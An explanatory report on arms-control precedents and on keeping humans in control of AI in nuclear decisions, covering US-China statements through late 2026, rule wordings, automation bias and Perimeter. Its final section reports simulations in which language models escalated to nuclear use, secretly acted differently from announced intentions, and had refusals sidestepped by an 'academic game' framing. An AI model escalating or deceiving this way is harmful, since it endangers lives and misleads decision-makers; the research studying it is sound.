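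In November 1999 the members signed an adapted treaty that replaced the limits on the two alliances with limits on individual countries. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia removed its forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia objected to this and complained that neither version of the treaty covered the Baltic states, which had joined NATO in 2004. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022) adds that Russia regarded the inspections as too intrusive and obstructed them when it could. The fact sheet rejects Russia's claim that NATO's growth could push the alliance over the treaty's ceilings, because those ceilings applied to a fixed group of Western signatories that never included the newer members.

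Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2007, although the treaty allowed only withdrawal, not suspension. Russia invaded Georgia the following year and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It formally withdrew from the treaty in November 2023, and NATO members suspended their own participation in response. By then the tank ceilings were a minor part of the conflict, and redrawing the flank map again would not have helped.

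### Banning weapons that few states want

States have also banned deployments in which they had little interest. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon. It doesn't ban conventional weapons in orbit or nuclear missiles that pass through space on their way to a target. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids fixing nuclear weapons to the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from shore. It doesn't restrict submarines, which were already a better place for missiles than the seabed because they can move and hide.

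Neither ban seems to have made the superpowers give up much, so the absence of these weapons is weak evidence that the treaties worked. The Soviet Union even deployed a missile that could send a nuclear warhead into a partial orbit before dropping it on a target. American officials decided this was legal because the warhead wouldn't complete a full orbit.

The Outer Space Treaty may matter more now than when states signed it. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites from orbit. Russia denied any plan to put nuclear weapons in space but vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the treaty's ban on doing so. The denial suggests that openly breaking the rule would hurt Russia politically, but it doesn't show that this would be enough to stop Russia if its leaders came to believe they needed the weapon.

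A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons could begin in a similar position. States would give up little by signing early, and other states would have a clear rule to invoke later. But as with Åland, years of compliance would not prove that states would obey the rule when they had a strong reason to break it.

### When better drafting would have helped

Some of these failures happened because a boundary no longer fit the facts, though the governments still wanted some limit. The flank zones followed the borders of a country that had broken up, and the ABM Treaty had no dividing line between long-range and short-range defenses. Negotiators could address such problems by redrawing a map or agreeing on a number. The ABM Treaty's definition by function also aged better than a list of parts would have. An AI agreement could similarly forbid originating a launch order by any automated system,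 rather than naming neural networks, and state in its main text that the rule covers technology not yet invented.

Clearer drafting would have done little to preserve the arms limits with Japan in 1934 or Russia in 2023. Both countries had adopted aims that their treaty partners opposed, and the limits broke down along with the wider relationship. The ABM Treaty ended for a different reason. The United States left when its relations with Russia were fairly good, because it wanted a defense against third countries and no longer thought the limit was worth the restriction. Rivals who trusted each other more could still abandon an AI limit for similar reasons, for instance if automated launch came to look like the only defense against a faster attack by a third party.

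A dispute over a treaty's wording can also be an early sign that a government wants to do something the treaty forbids. For 13 years, nobody in either government publicly argued that the ABM Treaty allowed tests of space lasers. That argument appeared two years after Reagan made missile defense a priority.

The ABM negotiators could draw a line between laboratory research and field testing, which is harder to do for AI. A space laser eventually has to be tested outside the laboratory, where a satellite may see it. Engineers can test launch software indoors against simulated attacks, and an operational version could run on the same computers. The treaty's limits on radars may be a more useful precedent. Negotiators couldn't watch every interceptor design, so they restricted the large, slow-to-build radars that a national defense would have needed. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a launch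 network that a state could not rebuild quickly or secretly.

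## What have rival governments agreed about AI in nuclear and military decisions?

No treaty limits what AI may decide about nuclear weapons, but several nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will stay in charge of using them. The United States and China did so jointly in 2024. They have talked about AI much more since then, but their accounts of what they agreed have become harder to reconcile.

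### From the Seoul blueprint to Lima

Britain, France and the United States were the first to commit themselves. In a 2022 paper for the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), they promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Because it includes "informing", the promise would cover the assessment of a possible missile attack as well as the order to respond.

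South Korea tried to spread the same commitment in September 2024, when it hosted the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. About 60 countries endorsed the summit's "Blueprint for Action", a non-binding document with almost the same nuclear wording. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the document.

China had joined a vaguer call to action at the 2023 summit, so it wasn't boycotting the process. It may have thought the nuclear clause was too broad, or objected to adopting language that three rival powers had written. Chinese officials also tend to argue that rules on military AI belong at the United Nations. They tend to say, too, that the most useful nuclear promise is never to use the weapons first, which China has promised and the United States has not.

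When President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's account of the meeting made the same point. The Lima sentence is much narrower than the Seoul clause because it covers only the decision, not the warning data and planning that lead up to it. That may be why China could accept it two months after refusing the blueprint. China may also have preferred a statement between two presidents to signing alongside 60 others.

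The two governments were already treating launch decisions and AI capability as separate subjects. The Lima sentence doesn't mention AI, although it appears in a paragraph about AI. In the next sentence, the leaders stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which implies that both countries will go on developing it. Biden also told Xi that the United States would keep acting to prevent others from using advanced American technology against its security. About two weeks later, on December 2, Washington restricted sales of advanced memory chips to China and added about 140 companies, most of them Chinese, to its export blacklist.

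The United States and China were also treating launch decisions separately from the weapons themselves. China had suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, and the talks were still suspended when Biden and Xi met.

### The Washington summit of September 2026

AI returned to the leaders' agenda in 2026, when President Donald Trump and Xi planned to meet four times. Xi opened the first summit, in Beijing in May, by asking whether the two countries could overcome the "Thucydides Trap", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The trap is the supposed tendency of a rising power and an established one to go to war, and is the popular form of the commitment problem. In July, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on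 leaders' AI consensus* (2026), a ministry spokesman said China was willing to implement the leaders' "important consensus" on AI, but didn't say what it was.

On September 20, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the United States and China alert each other to AI incidents that affected national security. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later.

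The US and China announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, and said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. For example, if an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese company's network by mistake, Washington might see it as a commercial problem while Beijing might see it as a cyberattack.

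China's account also included the principle that "AI must be kept under human control", alongside continued dialogue and joint prevention of misuse, which Stan (2026) reported in *'Always under human control'*. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats this principle as an echo of Lima, but the resemblance is weak. The leaders at Lima named one decision, while the September principle applies to all AI and names no decision, so it would be much harder to show that either side had broken it.

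In September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was wary of new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### What each side said about Shenzhen

Bessent described the aims of the dialogue in a speech in New York on November 10, nine days before the next meeting. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

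Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne quotes Bessent describing it in three ways:

- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI being super intelligence).
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
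- No "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These would be very different rules. The first would cover even a drone's choice of target, or software that switches a radar's focus from one aircraft to another. The second would allow AI to act alone in minor operations but require human involvement throughout a major one. The third could allow machines to run a whole campaign once a person had approved its start. Bessent was speaking in a television interview and may not have meant any of the three as exact wording, but without a text, the interview is the closest available statement of the terms.

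China's official accounts don't contain any of them. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report has the same sentence and nothing about military decisions. Both versions present this as Xi's view of what the two countries should do, whereas they record an action plan for "strategic stability" in the relationship as something the countries agreed on. The phrase about human control comes right after a reference to safety risks, so Xi may have been thinking of AI systems that escape their operators' control as much as of weapons.

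In the Chinese-language report, Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", a remark missing from the English version. Xi's sentence still uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, two months after the White House said both sides had agreed on the new name.

Xinhua's accounts are consistent with Bessent's, since a government that wanted AI always under human control would presumably not let it launch a major operation alone. But Xinhua published them before Bessent spoke, and there appears to be no public joint text on AI or later Chinese statement repeating the military wording. Trump's description was less specific than Bessent's. He said that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). More than a week after the meeting, neither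 government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The leaders did publish a joint text about nuclear weapons that day. President Vladimir Putin joined them in Shenzhen, and the three reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration's four points include fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court, but it doesn't mention AI or repeat the Lima sentence. Russia may have resisted including that sentence, or perhaps nobody proposed it. Putin said afterward that the declaration would not force anyone to comply, Reuters reported.

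| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same point |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | The channel, continued dialogue, and AI "under human control" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent: a human involved in any major military operation | Xi: AI should always remain "under human control"; no mention of military decisions |

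Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. That would be the obvious occasion to write down the understanding, but they will have to divide their time between AI and trade. Their tariff truce expires on January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and they also have to settle tariff cuts on some $30 billion of goods.

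### Why Shenzhen is the clearest case of the split

On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. In the CNBC interview, Bessent described both a race over capability and a shared limit on use. He defended the restrictions, said American laboratories had to keep their lead, and called Chinese models "dangerous" because attackers were using them. He then said the understanding about human involvement had "nothing to do with competition", as AsiaOne reports.

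By Bessent's account, the United States and China agreed on a use limit while they had no agreed capability limit and were openly fighting over the inputs to capability. The United States tries to limit AI capability only in China, and without China's consent. In the earlier bargaining example, by contrast, the two states traded concessions, one on development and the other on nuclear launch. As far as outsiders can tell, China got no chips in return for agreeing about human control and didn't make them a condition. The bargaining models would predict this if both governments already preferred to keep people in charge of major operations.

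The Shenzhen understanding is weak evidence that such a limit would hold under pressure, because there is no public sign that either government had been planning to let AI start a major operation by itself. The understanding may not have changed anyone's plans. Bessent's remark also doesn't settle whether the subjects will stay separate. China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over Taiwan, which was unrelated to their content, and it could suspend the AI dialogue over chips.

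Bessent and He, who prepared the September summit, are also economic officials. Neither commands forces or writes nuclear procedures, and public accounts of the meetings don't show that either country's armed forces have received new instructions.

### Russia, the United Nations and the wider record

In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, urged Russia and China to match the Western promise that only people would decide to use nuclear weapons. China partly did so at Lima. Russia has made no comparable joint commitment, and it has the best-known partly automated launch system, Perimeter. The Soviet Union built Perimeter in the 1980s to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. By most accounts, it checks for signs of a nuclear attack and a loss of contact with commanders, then passes launch authority to a small crew in a bunker. Russia could therefore promise human control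 and still keep Perimeter, depending on the wording of the promise.

Russia has generally argued that existing law is enough to govern military AI and has resisted new forums for discussing it. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in the military domain, with 159 votes in favor. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it.

Opposition was broader a year later, when the Assembly voted on a resolution about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The resolution warned that AI could shorten the time for decisions and make unintended use of nuclear weapons more likely, and it called on nuclear-armed states to keep human control and oversight of these systems. It passed on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council voted for it, and the United States, Russia, Britain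 and France voted against.

The three Western governments had promised human control in 2022, so they are unlikely to have opposed the principle. They more likely objected to the scope of the resolution, which covers NC3 as a whole and treats AI there mainly as a danger. A government that wants AI to sort warning data could support a rule about launch decisions and still vote against this resolution. Nuclear-armed states also tend to dislike it when states without nuclear weapons write rules for nuclear arsenals. The resolution's supporters can reply that a nuclear war started by mistake would kill their citizens too, and that the nuclear-armed governments have produced very little text of their own.

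Support for the summits on military AI has also fallen. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the closing document. China again did not endorse it, and this time neither did the United States. The United States had helped promote the Seoul blueprint, so its decision reflects the Trump administration's view of multilateral AI rules more than its view of nuclear launch.

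The NPT's members then met in New York in April and May 2026 for the conference they hold about every five years. A final document needs consensus, so a single state can block it. For the third conference in a row, members failed to agree on one, which left them with no agreed language on AI. The talks between Washington and Beijing stand out partly because there is so little progress elsewhere.

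### Is any of this arms control?

Lonergan, writing two weeks before Shenzhen, argues that the September measures are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. The dialogue and the incident channel wouldn't restrain either country's AI innovation or change the balance of AI power between them, and they have no means of verification or enforcement.

Both countries have reason to want such steps because they worry about AI's part in decisions on nuclear weapons. Lonergan cites a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned of strategic miscalculation and escalation. China's leaders have the additional worry that AI could threaten the Communist Party's own rule. But each country also sees AI as central to a contest it means to win, and expects military gains from it in intelligence, targeting and command.

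This is a convincing description of a dialogue and a hotline, and the Cold War had several similar measures. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1972 they agreed on rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea. Neither agreement removed weapons from either arsenal. The rules at sea worked well enough that the two navies kept meeting every year to review incidents, even when relations were very bad.

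Lima and Shenzhen fit the description less well because they concern what AI may decide. Lonergan's first test, whether a measure restrains innovation, would exclude every limit on use from arms control, including the ban on blinding lasers. Verification isn't a reliable test either, since most people count the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as arms control because it bans a whole class of weapons, even though it has no inspection system. It matters more whether both governments treat the Lima sentence as a limit. It isn't clear from their public statements whether they do, and they may disagree.

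### What is an unverified statement worth?

The United States and China have previously made a promise about nuclear weapons that neither side could check. In June 1998 President Bill Clinton and President Jiang Zemin agreed not to target nuclear missiles at each other's countries, as Clinton and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia had done in 1994. Nobody outside a missile base could see what target a missile's computer held, and a crew could load a new one within minutes. The agreement offered some protection against an accidental launch, at least for missiles that would then fall in the ocean, but it did nothing to prevent a deliberate attack, and critics called it empty. A promise about AI could be useful in the same limited way.

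The larger hope is that a statement will change what the other side expects. Suppose each of two states gets a payoff of 4 if neither automates its launch decisions and 2 if both do. If only one automates, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each state would then prefer to refrain only if it thinks the chance that its rival will refrain is more than two-thirds. A statement that raised its estimate from 60 percent to 70 percent would change its decision.

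The economist Robert Aumann objected to this kind of reasoning in 1990. A state that secretly planned to automate would still want its rival to refrain, because it would then get 3 instead of 2. It would therefore make the same promise as an honest state, and the rival should learn nothing from it. The objection applies fully to a sentence in a summit readout, because a state gives up almost nothing by saying it.

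A rival learns more from a statement when lying would be difficult or risky. A public rule gives officers and engineers a reason to object to a secret program or leak it. In the United States, Congress has made it policy by law that carrying out a president's nuclear decision must require positive human action, so a president who wanted to automate that step would have to get around a statute as well as a statement. China has fewer such obstacles that outsiders can see, so its promise is less informative to Washington, even if it is equally sincere.

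Statements can also prepare the way for binding agreements. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first jointly declared in 1985 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles and provided for inspections. The declaration gave both governments a common premise to argue from, though it didn't cause the treaty. It has had less effect since. The five main nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats.

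When a rule is vague and unwritten, rivals can disagree about whether one of them has broken it. If China let AI run part of its air defenses in a crisis over Taiwan, American officials might accuse it of breaking the Shenzhen understanding. Chinese officials could point out that, on the public record, Xi had said only that AI should remain under human control, and argue that it had.

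## What counts as human control over a nuclear decision?

A president could personally order a nuclear launch after software had detected an apparent attack, judged it to be real, written the response options and recommended one. Whether this counts as human control depends on how much of the process an agreement covers. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements have to turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. To do that, negotiators would need to know what AI could do at each stage and which wording would prohibit it.

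### The steps from warning to launch

Procedures differ between countries and many details are secret, but retaliating against a missile attack takes roughly eight steps: detecting a launch, assessing the warning, preparing options, advising the leader, deciding, authenticating the order, transmitting it and executing it.

Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines, and radars pick up the missile later in its flight. American systems already automate part of this work (Agahi, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, 2026). AI could find fainter signals or tell a missile from a fire. Officers then assess whether the warning is real and how large the attack is. AI could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single estimate, and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for such technology. A ban on AI "deciding to use nuclear weapons" would not affect detection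 or assessment, although a leader who hears that an attack is 98 percent certain may feel there is little left to decide.

Planners next match weapons to targets and estimate the consequences. Armed forces are already developing AI for conventional planning. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes US Army research on software that generates and evaluates tactical plans when time is short. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) discusses Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to bring AI agents into military planning. If similar software prepared nuclear options, it could leave out a sensible one, such as waiting for more information, and the leader might never notice.

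Advisers then recommend a course of action, and AI could do the same or predict how the enemy would respond. The ban would not cover this, because advice is not a decision. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) calls "human-in-the-loop" a vague description because systems that advise commanders can shape lethal decisions without carrying them out.

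The only step the ban clearly covers is the leader's decision to launch. After that, the armed forces have to confirm that the order is genuine, send it and carry it out. AI could check the leader's identity, route the message around damaged networks and replace the launch crew. If it accepted a forged order, the result could be a launch that no leader had chosen, even though nobody had given AI the authority to decide.

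Replacing the crew would also remove people who might refuse. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes several safeguards that nuclear-armed states have developed. Some ensure that forces act only on genuine orders, for example through cryptographic codes. Others check the order itself, by requiring more than one person to act or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality. Leaders have good reason to want secure codes, which protect their authority, but often resist checks on their orders. A government might therefore automate its launch crews while promising that a human makes the decision.

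### Three possible wordings

Negotiators could choose among three rules of increasing strictness about what reaches the leader:

- **Final-decision rule:** a human makes the final decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **Critical-action rule:** a human is involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out that decision.
- **No-input rule:** no AI output enters warning or advice.

The table reads each rule literally and assumes that every step counts as critical.

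| Step | Final-decision rule | Critical-action rule | No-input rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a launch | AI may act alone | AI may act with a person involved | No AI |
| Assessing the warning | AI may act alone | AI may act with a person involved | No AI |
| Preparing options | AI may act alone | AI may act with a person involved | No AI |
| Advising the leader | AI may act alone | AI may act with a person involved | No AI |
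| Deciding | A person decides | A person must be involved | Not covered |
| Authenticating the order | AI may act alone | AI may act with a person involved | Not covered |
| Transmitting the order | AI may act alone | AI may act with a person involved | Not covered |
| Executing the order | AI may act alone | AI may act with a person involved | Not covered |

The final-decision rule, which is close to the Lima statement, would prevent a machine from starting a nuclear war on its own authority, but it would not stop a person from acting on bad information from a machine. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a CNN report of such a case during the war with Iran. The US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons program. Military planes were in the air before anyone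 discovered the error. A rule about who makes the final decision would not have helped, because no AI had the authority to order the operation.

The critical-action rule covers more, but it depends on what "critical" and "involved" mean. The Biden administration adopted similar wording for the US government in an October 2024 framework. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that the framework barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing or executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons, with no waivers. But it allowed intelligence reports based solely on AI output if they carried a warning to the reader. Such a report might seem routine at first and become critical a week later, when the president reads it in a crisis.

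"Involved" could also mean very little. Suppose software discards 997 of 1,000 suspicious signals and shows an officer the other three. The officer is involved in the assessment, but nobody has looked at most of the evidence.

The no-input rule would prevent both problems if states could apply it, but it is hard to decide what counts as AI. The Brookings glossary by American experts defines AI as machines performing tasks that normally need human intelligence, such as recognizing patterns. That could include older radar software that sorts missiles from other objects, so a state might have to dismantle part of its existing warning system. States would also need to combine the rule with the final-decision rule, because it doesn't cover what happens after the leader receives advice.

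### Perimeter and decisions made in advance

Perimeter, the Soviet system that can pass launch authority to a bunker crew after an attack, shows how a state can delegate part of a launch decision. By most accounts, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. Once authorized, the crew could launch rockets that broadcast orders to the remaining nuclear forces.

Russia could argue that Perimeter satisfies the final-decision rule, because a leader chooses to switch it on and a crew chooses to launch. It would be harder to argue that Perimeter satisfies the critical-action rule, because automated sensors help determine whether the crew receives authority to launch. The no-input rule might not apply, because a government could deny that 1980s electronics are AI. A rule covering "any automated system" would avoid that argument.

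Partial delegation arguably also makes a hasty launch less likely. A Soviet leader who received an unclear warning could switch on Perimeter and wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible if an attack killed the leadership. The danger is that sensors and communications might fail together in a conventional war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats Perimeter as a precedent for automated launch decisions and suggests that such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Those states would have the most reason to fear that a first strike could destroy their command.

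### Do people defer to AI advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. If this bias is strong, a person can approve a machine's recommendation without exercising much judgment. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject good automated advice.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, used advice in a simple military task. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones and practiced five times with feedback. They then identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, they received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether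 they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among those with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while those who know more understand its limits. People also switched more on harder tasks and less if they had done well during practice. But these figures don't measure mistakes, since switching to a correct answer is a good use of the advice.

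In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured mistakes directly. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They examined the easier rounds in which AI contradicted a participant's first answer.

| Share of these rounds | West Point cadets | Similar members of the public |
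|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These percentages include both rounds with good advice and rounds with bad advice. In a separate analysis of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated chance of about 8 percent of following it, and the public about 18 percent, after adjusting for other differences. Training may explain the gap, though the study could not show this.

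Both groups ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice, so the results do not support the idea that people approve whatever a machine recommends. Rejecting a correct output can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after overriding a combat system that had identified the plane correctly.

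The experiment is still a poor match for nuclear warning. Participants saw the aircraft and formed an opinion before the AI gave its answer, while a president may know only what the warning system reports. The stakes were also far lower than in a nuclear decision, since the cadets were earning a small course bonus. The study did not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a system raises no alarm.

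People also make more automation-bias errors with systems that are consistently very accurate than with systems whose accuracy varies, according to an earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues. Operators might therefore scrutinize a warning system less after it had worked well for years, and so be less likely to catch a failure.

Operators can also defer to an AI because of their orders rather than their psychology. Keating cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI targeting system, early in the Gaza war. Kahn and colleagues think reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If so, training the operators would not have solved the problem, because they were following the rules.

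### The false alarm of 1983

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack to his superiors. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more missiles, that ground radars had not confirmed the launch, and that he did not fully trust the new system. The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflecting off clouds, not missile engines.

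Petrov had no authority to launch anything. He assessed warnings, a job that the final-decision rule would let a government give entirely to software. The critical-action rule would keep an officer in that job but could not guarantee that the officer would doubt the warning. Petrov was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses. His doubt fits Horowitz and Kahn's finding about people who know the most about AI, but one case is very little evidence.

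Petrov's story can also make human judgment look more reliable than it is. He became famous because he was right, but an officer who dismissed a real attack for the same reasons would have made a terrible mistake. Petrov's superiors might have rejected the alarm if he had passed it on.

### Could AI make warning safer?

AI might have caught the error before Petrov had to. Agahi describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other software could compare a suspected launch's heat signature with those of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. Technical failures have caused several false alarms, including one in 1980 when a bad computer chip made American displays show Soviet missiles that did not exist. A serious drawback of the no-input rule is that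 it would forbid tools that might prevent such errors.

The main reply is that recognizing a missile is only part of the assessment. As Agahi notes, deciding whether a launch is a threat requires political and military context that an AI system may lack. Developers also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train such a system on. They can use test launches and simulations, but an enemy could attack in an unfamiliar way or try to deceive the software.

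Better software could also make people less careful. In a hypothetical case, a warning system produces 1,000 false signals over many years, and officers wrongly accept one of them. AI then removes 95 percent of the false signals, leaving 50. If officers trust these more and wrongly accept 1 in 25, there will be two dangerous errors instead of one. The AI reduces dangerous errors only if officers wrongly accept fewer than 1 in 50 of the remaining false signals. Testing the software alone therefore could not establish whether the whole system had become safer.

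The number of independent checks that remain also matters. American crews look for confirmation from two types of sensor, usually satellites and radars, because both are unlikely to make the same mistake at once. If one AI model interprets the data from both, a flaw in the model could make them appear to agree.

Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisit their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that governments are integrating AI into nuclear systems before they have adequate safeguards, and calls for every nuclear-armed state to review how its systems could fail. On this evidence, a rule that allows AI as an extra check on false alarms looks better than a complete ban. The rule would have to prevent AI from raising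 an alarm by itself, and officers would need to see the underlying sensor data.

### How much time does a leader have?

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents, and a missile from a nearby submarine may take less than 15. An American president is commonly estimated to have under 10 minutes to decide whether to launch before the warheads land.

Suppose detection and assessment take 8 minutes, reaching the leader takes 4, and sending and executing an order takes 8. If the incoming missile has a 30-minute flight, the leader has 10 minutes to decide. If AI reduces detection and assessment to 3 minutes, the leader has 15. But if a submarine's missile will arrive in 12 minutes, the leader has no time to decide, even with the faster assessment. A state that insisted on launching before impact would then be tempted to automate the decision or delegate it in advance.

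The deadline for a launch decision comes partly from policy. A government whose submarines can survive an attack does not have to launch on warning, and waiting for confirmation would give its leader far more time than AI could. China has traditionally planned to retaliate after an attack, although the US Defense Department says China is moving toward an ability to launch on warning. A promise of human control from either the United States or China would be worth more if that country also had a policy of waiting for confirmation.

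AI could save leaders minutes in a nuclear decision, but neither side's leader may gain any extra time to think if both sides' forces also react faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Language models could influence nuclear decisions through planning and advice, so researchers have tested how they behave in simulated crises. The most detailed of these experiments, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

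On each turn, the models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each model then announced an intended action and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from surrender through conventional fighting to full nuclear war. An accident rule occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the affected player knew it was an accident.

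In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Three games reached full strategic war. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the accident rule raised it to full war. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Nuclear moves led the opponent to de-escalate only 25 percent of the time.

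Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline, and its win rate against other models rose from zero to 75 percent. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, but the result is worrying because a real missile warning comes with a deadline. A model that seemed cautious in a test without a deadline might give different advice once missiles had been launched.

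Other experiments have found that small changes in presentation also affect models' decisions. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a game in which only one country had nuclear weapons and using them guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. Several models refused to answer a direct question about launching, so the researchers framed the choice as an academic game. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English. The same paper cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions.

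These games can reveal that a model's advice is unstable or that safety training fails under some conditions, but not how often a real military system would recommend a nuclear strike. Payne's games had artificial victory conditions and gave the models roles, including that of a leader with a high tolerance for risk. An armed force would probably use a specially trained system with different instructions, and its advice would compete with that of human officials. Payne also states that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions.

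Payne also did not have people play the same games, so the 95 percent figure does not show that the models were more aggressive than people would have been. Payne does cite an earlier study of a US-China crisis in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. This is a good reason to keep language models from recommending nuclear options until there is much stronger evidence that their advice is reliable, but it is less relevant to software that only checks a radar signal.

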